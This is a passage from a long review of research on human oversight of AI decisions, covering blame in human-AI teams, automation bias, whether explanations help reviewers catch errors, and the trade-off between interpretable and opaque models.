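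A nurse who rescues a patient after an alert fails to sound is in the same position as the first crew. If she writes only "patient unwell, doctor called", the technicians may never learn that the alert failed, and the next patient may not be rescued in time.

### Whom people blame

The public and the courts often assign blame before investigators have finished, and may not follow any of these measures. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other ready to intervene. When only one made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that one, whether human or machine.

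The pattern changed when the driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the supervisor failed to intervene. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine, and blamed the machine less than when no human shared control. In one study, participants rated a fully automated car 75.6 out of 100 for blame and causal responsibility. They rated the machine 59.5 when it drove with a human supervising, and 48.5 when it supervised a human driver. The difference between the human's and the machine's ratings ranged from about 17 points in the first two studies to less than 3 in the largest, which had 2,000 participants.

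*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in office work. Across four experiments, about 1,800 participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, for example by discriminating against applicants. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. When participants judged someone else, they rated the human employee's responsibility at about 65 out of 100 if the other member was an AI system, and between 51 and 55 if it was a human colleague.

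In the first experiment, participants imagined being on the team, and even took more responsibility themselves when their partner was an AI (47.8) than when it was a human (40.8). They still assigned slightly more than half to the AI, so the blame shifted only partly towards the human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute part of this shift to a belief that AI has less freedom to choose its actions. They measured this belief but did not vary it, so their evidence for the explanation is weaker than their evidence for the shift. They also did not register their plans in advance.

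Other results suggest that the shift depends on how the people and machines divide the work. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants, about humans and machines that acted independently of each other. Participants blamed whichever had broken a rule, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. People may put extra blame on someone who supervises a machine because they think she could have stopped it.

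An experiment with 50 people supports that interpretation. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed participants simulated car journeys that ended too late. During each journey, the human had to decide whether to drive or let the AI drive. Participants held the human more responsible if the other choice would have got the car there on time, which is something like a but-for test. Their judgments of the AI depended mostly on how much it had contributed to the delay.

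Holding an overseer responsible because she could have changed the outcome can be unfair if she had little reason to intervene. A loan officer who overrules one recommendation in 1,000 has about 1% of the responsibility by Douer and Meyer's measure, yet people who know only that she worked with an AI system may assign her half or more. Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. With records of what information the system gave her and how long she had to decide, a court or an employer could consider what she could reasonably have done differently, as well as whether a different decision would have changed the result.

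## Whether explanations help people catch a system's errors

It is fair to blame an overseer for missing an error only if a competent person in her position would usually have caught it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested how well doctors notice that an AI system is failing. Their 48 participants included 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from a system they believed had been 96% accurate in validation.

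The researchers had edited the advice so that it got worse over four blocks of ten recordings. It was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the fourth block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, and these first answers did not become significantly less accurate. The recordings had therefore not become harder, and the participants did worse because they followed bad advice. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline.

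Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the participants failed the first standard because they did no better than the 90% the AI would have scored alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI alone but worse than they would have done without it.

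Making people judge for themselves before they see a machine's advice is a common remedy for following it too readily, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for AI agents. It didn't help in this study. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The participants who judged first had lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the AI, although their answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants, having heard that the AI was 96% accurate, may have taken each disagreement as a sign of their own mistake.

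Other research supports judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes a researcher, Xu, who found that people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before thinking for themselves. Physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first. A hospital that wants its nurses to judge first should test whether doing so helps with its own alert.

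The heart-sound study has acknowledged limits. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information. The AI's performance declined quickly, and everyone met the four blocks in the same order. The mismatched pictures appeared only when the AI was always wrong, so it is unclear which of these two changes caused the poor results in that block. In practice, faults may be subtler and doctors are busier. Participants also received no reasons for the AI's advice, so the study shows how people oversee a system without explanations.

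### When the outcomes contradict the AI

The participants who classified heart sounds could check the AI only against what they heard and saw. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave their participants better evidence in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In two online experiments, 223 people who said they were physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the participants learned whether the patient had recovered.

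The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

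| | Label: highly sensitive | Label: less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: patients who got the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' choices kept them from seeing much of the evidence. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive", leaving about three untreated for comparison. In the second, they saw most treated patients recover and had few chances to learn that untreated patients recovered just as often.

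The physicians weren't necessarily careless. They knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had been tested, and doctors normally have good reason to follow an established classification. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring may have been sensible at first but argue that the recoveries should have changed the physicians' ratings by the end.

### Experience and accuracy

Experience gives some protection against a machine's errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong,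 the inexperienced chose correctly 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

These results are a clear case of automation bias. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these percentages to ordinary screening. The suggestions came from a simulated system and were wrong far more often than in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI, so the problem may lie partly in taking advice from any source.

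*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that an AI's false findings misled inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. Nine readers rated brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. The inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

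A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the median reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI switched on. Similarly, a night without pages may reassure the ward's nurse about a patient she would otherwise have checked.

A doctor who reads a scan correctly may still act on an AI system's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an experiment in which trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. They changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly.

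In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found evidence that a more accurate AI system can make people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge from job applications whether candidates had strong mathematical ability. Some had no AI, and the others each had a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their tool was.

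Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% tool spent no extra time and followed its advice more often. Recruiters with the 85% tool also did slightly worse than those with the 75% tool on a score that combined correctness with confidence.

The evidence from this experiment that a better AI led to worse decisions is weaker than people often claim. Recruiters were right about 74% of the time with the better tool and 75% with the worse one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The difference in the combined score was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06), and Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. He also points out that the recruiters would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation from the better tool. They may have been inattentive,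 but they also overruled it too often.

Participants also ignored good advice in a study by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which Buijsman describes. They tried to identify fake hotel reviews and scored 55.5% alone and 53.9% with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. General advice to trust a system more or less therefore won't get an overseer to rely on it appropriately. She has to be able to tell its right outputs from its wrong ones.

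### Why people stop checking

Doctors who use AI may already be getting out of practice, one of the "ironies of automation" Bainbridge described. Sánchez reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI. The comparison wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients could also explain the drop.

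Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe two further problems. The first is complacency, which means checking a machine too seldom because it has worked well so far. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. A nurse with eight patients is therefore more likely to become complacent than a participant in a quiet laboratory.

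The second problem is loss of situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People gain much of this awareness by doing the work. In an experiment that Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995, people who had relied on a fully automated adviser understood the situation less well and took longer to decide when it failed. If the alert has been monitoring a patient all night, the nurse may know the latest score but not how the patient has changed since midnight.

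Dell'Acqua adds an economic explanation. In his model, a person sees a machine's signal about a candidate and can either follow it or pay a cost to find out the truth. Let P be the probability, given the signal, that the candidate is good, and C the cost of checking as a share of the value of a right decision. The person checks only if

C < P < 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.1. If a mediocre tool leaves P at 0.8, the 20% chance of error makes checking worthwhile, so the person checks and gets the right answer. If a better tool raises P to 0.95, checking isn't worth the effort, so the person follows the tool and is wrong 5% of the time. The better tool leads to more mistakes, though it also saves the person a lot of work. In this model, checking always reveals the truth. On a hospital ward it doesn't, because a patient may look well when checked and collapse hours later.

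On this account, inattention is partly a reasonable response to the effort of checking, so warning people about it may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Buijsman reports an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem it was poorly suited to. Their answers were 16% worse than those of consultants without AI, and 29% worse if they had first had a short training session on using it.

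### Explanations that did not help

The most common kinds of explanation have had disappointing results, even though showing people where to look should help if they miss errors because checking is hard. Buijsman cites four studies, published between 2020 and 2023, in which people saw either scores for how much each feature mattered or counterfactual explanations. Their reliance on the system and their overall performance improved little or not at all. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about explanations based on features or rules.

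Language models can write explanations that are easier to read, but these may make errors harder to catch. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports experiments with explanations that varied in persuasiveness. The explanations made people follow the AI more, but their average accuracy didn't improve, because their agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as their agreement with right ones. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with persuasive explanations than with neutral ones or none.

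Wrong explanations can reduce people's accuracy more than correct ones improve it. Solan (2026), in *Study*, describes a randomised trial in which junior medical students made diagnoses with AI-written explanations. Misleading explanations significantly lowered their accuracy, but correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes has one panel missing. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence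 rose only after they saw the explanation.

### Explanations that made checking easier

Explanations have helped more when they made the system's answers easier to check. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this by having people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Finding the route through a hard maze takes much longer than checking whether a marked route crosses a wall. On hard tasks, people followed fewer wrong answers when they had explanations than when they saw only the AI's predictions. They followed more wrong answers when the explanations were difficult to understand, and fewer when they could earn a bonus for being right.

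These results fit Dell'Acqua's inequality. If an explanation lowers C from 0.1 to 0.02, a person who would have accepted a 5% chance of error now has reason to check.

Buijsman cites two more experiments in which explanations seemed to help. Sander de Jong and colleagues gave people partial explanations, designed to make them think for themselves. These people followed the AI's errors less often and performed better overall. Nicolas Spatola had people solve reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so when its answers got worse. That decline resembles the one in the heart-sound study, which suggests that explanations might have helped some participants there notice it.

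Cohen and colleagues also found a task on which explanations helped. They gave 80 people ten questions each from the logic section of the US law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Each group of 20 saw different information with the answers.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
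|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| An explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities for each possible answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. This is probably because the explanation of a logic question is an argument, so a reader can check each step against the text of the question. In a similar experiment with the visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers. This was the lowest rate of any group with AI help, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, a reader has to match a sentence about shapes to the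 picture, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle.

The explanations of the visual puzzles came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than ChatGPT-5, so better explanations from ChatGPT-5 may account for some of the difference between the two tasks. Even the most successful group missed more than half of the AI's errors.

Showing people the evidence may work better than describing the system's reasoning. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compared explanations of an AI fact-checker's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and a plain certainty score. Its main conclusion, however, was that access to the underlying sources strongly affected people's decisions. Sánchez suggests that the same principle could explain why AI helps doctors find growths and tumours but has helped less with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can quickly inspect a spot that the AI has marked, but to check a full diagnosis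 she must redo most of the reasoning. No study in the review tested that explanation.

### What the pooled results show

A single experiment may depend on an unusual task or group of people, so Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. This second difference was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and came mainly from tasks that involved making decisions. Explanations made no significant difference on average.

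Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the two together tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. This may be because someone who is good at a task can also tell when advice about it is wrong. If so, oversight works worst where the AI is better than an organisation's staff, which is also where the organisation has the strongest reason to use it.

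An average can also hide explanations that work. If most experiments test feature scores and a few test explanations that people can check, the pooled effect will be close to that of feature scores. The average is still a reason for a hospital to be cautious about buying an ordinary explanation tool, since the tool will probably provide one of the common kinds of explanation.

### Did the explanations explain anything?

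Buijsman prefers to read the disappointing results as a sign that the explanations in those studies explained nothing, although the simplest reading is that explanations don't help people catch errors. Most philosophers think that someone who grasps an explanation of a thing can predict it better. In several of the studies, however, people who had seen explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case. If they hadn't come to understand the system, their failure to catch its errors is little evidence of whether understanding it would help.

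This is a good reason not to dismiss explanations altogether, but the argument risks becoming impossible to refute. If every explanation that fails to help counts as no explanation, no experiment could show that explanations are useless. Buijsman avoids this by relying on a separate test, whether people can predict the system's outputs, which they can pass or fail before anyone measures whether they catch errors. Asking them whether they understood would not be enough. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people given the language model's explanations rated their understanding at 4.1 out of 5 but corrected the fewest errors of any group.

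The successful experiments don't clearly support Buijsman's reading either. Someone who sees a marked route cross a wall knows that the answer is wrong but has learned nothing about how the AI finds routes. An argument about a logic question can help a reader even if the model reached its answer in some other way. In both cases the explanation helped people check the answer but may not have helped them understand the system. For the nurse, a link from the alert's summary to the original readings might therefore be more useful than an accurate account of which part of the risk model raised the score.

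But some errors aren't visible in the case itself. A patient on beta blockers may have a normal pulse, a low score and no obvious sign of trouble. The nurse has reason to doubt that score only if she knows the model lowers it for a normal pulse without accounting for medication. Understanding the system could help her catch this error even if it doesn't help her detect a slipped sensor clip.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by using a risk model simple enough for the researchers to know exactly how it works. They would assign nurses at random to five groups, all of which would see the model's score for each patient:

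- the score alone;
- the score with an accurate account of how the model produced it;
- the score with the original readings, laid out so that they are quick to check;
- the score with both the account and the readings;
- the score with a one-line warning that the model is unreliable for patients on beta blockers.

The researchers would first test whether the account helped nurses predict the model's scores for new patients. If it didn't, they would have to write a better one before going on. They would then mix two kinds of wrong score in with the correct ones, some caused by faulty readings and some by the model's failure to factor in medication, and count how many of each the nurses caught. They would also count how many correct scores the nurses wrongly rejected, since a nurse who rejected every score would catch all the errors.

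If nurses who could predict the model caught no more errors of either kind than those who saw only the score, that would be strong evidence that explanations don't help with this task. If they caught more, that would support Buijsman's interpretation. If the readings helped and the account didn't, the benefit would come from easier checking. If the one-line warning worked as well as the full account for patients on beta blockers, nurses would need to know where the model fails but not why.

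The experiment would need each group to judge about 350 wrong scores to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of errors caught, even if all the judgments were independent. Cohen and colleagues had 80 wrong answers per group. The errors should also be rare, because people who see four errors in every ten answers have more reason to stay alert than a nurse whose system is usually right. If one score in 50 were wrong, each group would have to judge about 17,500 scores in total.

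## Whether accountability costs performance

Even if good explanations help reviewers catch errors, an organisation may have to give something up to get them. People who say that accountability reduces performance can mean three things: models that people can understand may be less accurate than opaque ones, human review may slow decisions down or make them worse, and it may be harder to work out afterwards what caused a result when a person contributed more to the decision. A hospital could face any one of these problems without the others.

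### Accuracy and models that people can read

In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rose. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, such as a table of patients' ages and blood pressures, in which each entry means something to a person.

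One of her examples is COMPAS, a program whose scores Wisconsin judges may consider at sentencing. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the design secret. A machine-learning algorithm produced an alternative model with only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models made each kind of mistake at similar rates. Both could still be poor predictors, but COMPAS's secret design does not make it more accurate than the three rules.

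Longer forms are also more likely to contain typing errors. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Being able to read a model can also help people improve it. Rudin's team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from old and messy records. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results and correcting the data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin recalls that simple models let her discuss the predictions with power engineers, whose comments exposed problems in the data.

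### Why a simple model may do as well

Rudin's explanation relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose error L(f) is close to that of the best model, f*:

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Here ε is the small loss of accuracy that the developer will accept. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

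The set tends to be large when the data are noisy, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime within two years, which may depend on whether they find a job. Records made beforehand don't contain that information, so a complicated model has little advantage over a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) links a large Rashomon effect to the existence of simple, accurate models. This is a tendency, so a developer still has to look for such a model and may not find one.

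Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show in theory why the cost can go either way. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the lowest error that any model of the permitted type could reach. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because developers have limited data and may not pick the best model of that type. A rule that permits only interpretable models can never reduce approximation error, but it can reduce estimation error, because developers have fewer ways to mistake a chance feature of the data for a real pattern.

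Suppose the best opaque model would be wrong 3% of the time and the best interpretable one 4%. With plenty of data, estimation might add 1 point to the opaque model's error and half a point to the interpretable model's, so the opaque model has the lower total error, 4% compared with 4.5%. With little data, estimation might add 4 points to the opaque model's error and 1 point to the interpretable model's, so the interpretable model has the lower total, 5% compared with 7%. The argument that the best explainable algorithm can't beat the best algorithm overall is therefore true only of approximation error, which is the 3% and 4% in this example.

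Buijsman lists this paper among empirical results that find no clear trade-off, but it is a theoretical analysis. *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), also on his list, does report an experiment. Andrew Bell and colleagues compared models for two public-policy problems. Their measures of explainability included whether people could anticipate a model's output or identify its most important feature. Opaque models could be as explainable to people as supposedly interpretable ones, partly because more information about a model sometimes confused the participants. A hospital that gives up accuracy for a simple model should therefore check that its staff understand it better than they would an opaque one.

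### What recent comparisons found

The best opaque models for tables are now foundation models, which can make predictions about a new table from labelled examples without further training. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) compared one of these models, TabICLv2, with their own interpretable method, TICL³. TICL³ fits a simple formula to the whole dataset, then corrects it for each new case using up to 400 similar past cases. The resulting score is a baseline plus a contribution from each feature.

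The table gives average accuracy on four collections of classification problems. The explainable boosting machine is an older interpretable model that adds up the separate effects of the features. Tree-based models, which combine many decision trees, are opaque.

| Collection (number of datasets) | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | Best tree-based model | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
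| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 81.7% | 79.9% | 77.9% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.4% | 82.5% |

TICL³ was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 but more accurate than the best tree-based models. So a hospital that replaced an older opaque model with TICL³ might gain accuracy, while one that already used the best foundation model would probably lose a little.

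The results are limited because Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training cases per dataset, far fewer than large hospitals have. The method also depends on an opaque foundation model, which selects the similar cases and supplies the predictions that the formula imitates. If the ward used TICL³, the nurse could see how much a normal pulse had lowered tonight's score but not why the method had compared this patient with those 400 others.

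Developers' tests of their own methods also warrant caution. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) introduced KernelICL and reported that it came within 0.2% of an opaque model on 55 datasets. When Eisenberg and colleagues tested KernelICL against the newer TabICLv2, its better version trailed by 0.5 to 4.6 points. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who run comparisons to introduce a new model may unintentionally favour it, which could apply to both the KernelICL paper and Eisenberg and colleagues' paper.

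An average can also hide a large loss on one task. *XNNTab* (2025) compares interpretable and opaque models on seven datasets using F1, a score out of 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The best interpretable model scored 0.001 higher than the best opaque one on one dataset and 0.064 lower on another.

Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but did not compare them with opaque models. No method was consistently best at classification, so a hospital would have to try several. Methods that searched for especially compact models also took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The extra time may matter little for a model that a hospital trains once and uses for a year.

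Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it lets buyers see how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

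### Where nobody has built a readable rival

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Developers who insist on an interpretable model then lose some accuracy.

Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Still, some interpretable networks have performed nearly as well as opaque ones in image recognition. Rudin describes one that classifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with parts of training photographs, and shows the user the comparisons it used.

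No interpretable model can write and reason across subjects the way frontier language models do, so a company that wants an agent to write software can't use a three-rule model instead. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes use that needed a fully opaque model, but her examples were tasks such as predicting reoffending or scoring credit.

Organisations can still avoid using a language model where a narrower tool would do. The ward's screen could show the score, the latest readings and the most recent note instead of the model's summary. The nurse would lose a convenient summary, but there would be no risk of a model leaving out a worrying number.

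### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

A less accurate system can lead to better decisions if people are better at correcting it. Let e be the share of cases the system gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she wrongly overrides. If each case has one right answer, the final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the system's errors that she misses, and the second counts the errors she introduces.

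Suppose an opaque system is wrong in 4% of cases and an explainable one in 5%, a gap close to the one Eisenberg and colleagues measured. The reviewer corrects 10% of the opaque system's errors and 40% of the explainable system's, and wrongly overrides 1% of right outputs from either. In 10,000 decisions, the results would be:

| Arrangement | System's errors | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final errors |
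|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, with review | 400 | 40 | 96 | 456 (4.56%) |
| Explainable, with review | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 (3.95%) |
| Opaque, no review | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 (4%) |
| Explainable, no review | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 (5%) |

If the hospital must have a reviewer, it should choose the explainable system. With review, the two systems would make equally many errors if she corrected 27.8% of the explainable system's errors. But the opaque system makes fewer errors when she doesn't review it, and the reviewed explainable system then leads by only 5 errors in 10,000. To keep any lead, she has to correct more than 39% of the explainable system's errors, which is optimistic, since reviewers in most of the experiments on explanations corrected a smaller share.

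A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

ed > (1 − e)f

With the opaque system, she would have to correct more than 24% of its errors to make up for overriding 1% of its right outputs. Breaking even gets harder as systems improve. A system that is wrong in only 0.5% of cases makes 50 errors in 10,000. She would introduce about 100 by overriding right outputs, so she would add more errors than she removed even if she caught all 50. At that override rate, no reviewer can reduce the total number of errors once the system's error rate falls below about 0.99%.

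In practice, people may override far more than 1% of correct outputs. Buijsman describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants who had heard that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time. If the model had been that accurate, at least 14 of every 19 disagreements would have been with correct answers. The participants were lay people doing a simulated task, so trained staff might do better.

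Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. In the example, the reviewer of the opaque system introduces 96 errors and corrects 40. Her review still reduces total harm if each correction prevents more than 2.4 times as much harm as each mistaken override causes. A nurse who catches missed emergencies and sometimes calls a doctor unnecessarily could easily meet that standard, but one who mostly cancels pages might not.

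Managers may also want a reviewer in case the system breaks down. Suppose the system is normally wrong in 0.5% of cases, but in 20% on days when something has failed. A reviewer who corrects 10% of errors and overrides 1% of right outputs would prevent a net 120 errors per 10,000 decisions on bad days but add about 95 on normal ones. The system would have to be broken on about 44% of days before constant review reduced the total number of errors. It would be better to check a sample of cases every day and bring in reviewers when the sample shows a problem.

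Review can also help if it concentrates on doubtful cases. Suppose the opaque system can flag the 10% of cases that contain half its errors. The same reviewer, looking only at those 1,000 cases, would correct 20 errors and introduce 8. That would leave 388 errors, fewer than any arrangement in the table, for a tenth of the work. This works only if the system can recognise its doubtful cases, which the hospital would have to test.

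None of these calculations justifies removing the people who can switch a system off or hear an appeal. Buijsman argues that shutdown and appeal procedures improve decisions over time because they help organisations find and correct mistakes. These procedures also help give people things they are owed that an error rate doesn't measure, including a reason for the decision that affects them.

### The time that review takes

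Reviewing 20,000 tasks a day for 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Automatically approving routine cases saves most of that time, and for many tasks that saving is the reason for using AI.

Delay can also be dangerous. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019, which involved an automatic alarm but no AI. To avoid false callouts, French fire alarms do not notify the fire brigade automatically. An employee on his third day received the message "fire" without an exact location and sent a guard to look. The guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than half an hour passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade.

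A different default could have kept human review without that delay. The alarm could have called the fire brigade immediately and let staff cancel the call if they found no fire. The ward's alert already works this way, which is sensible when a false alarm does much less harm than a late response.

Some decisions leave no time for either arrangement. In the 2018 Uber crash, the car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but first warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Nobody could have acted on that warning in time, whatever the driver should have been watching.

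### Whether shared decisions hide who is responsible

Chiodo and colleagues also claim that there is an "unavoidable trade-off" between legal responsibility and explainability. They use an idea from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their model, the outside source is a person. They distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a program that plans car journeys:

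- **Trivial monitoring:** the person can stop the program but can't otherwise change its output. The driver takes the suggested route or ignores it.
- **Endpoint action:** the program asks one question that can change the result, and the person's answer is the output. The driver chooses among several routes. In computing theory this is a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction:** the program asks repeatedly, with no limit set in advance, and the answers can change what it does next. The driver says she wants to visit her sister, answers several questions and may end up with advice to take the train. This is a Turing reduction.

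A reduction solves one problem by using answers to another. A Turing reduction can solve more problems with the same source of answers, so Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction makes the best use of a person's knowledge. Such interaction also lets the person notice trouble earlier, for example if a credit system's question is about something that should play no part in the decision.

But every answer the person gives creates new paths the program might take, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. Chiodo and colleagues treat predicting what will happen and explaining what has happened as the same thing. They conclude that even a full log may not show how the person's answers influenced the result, and that this creates responsibility gaps.

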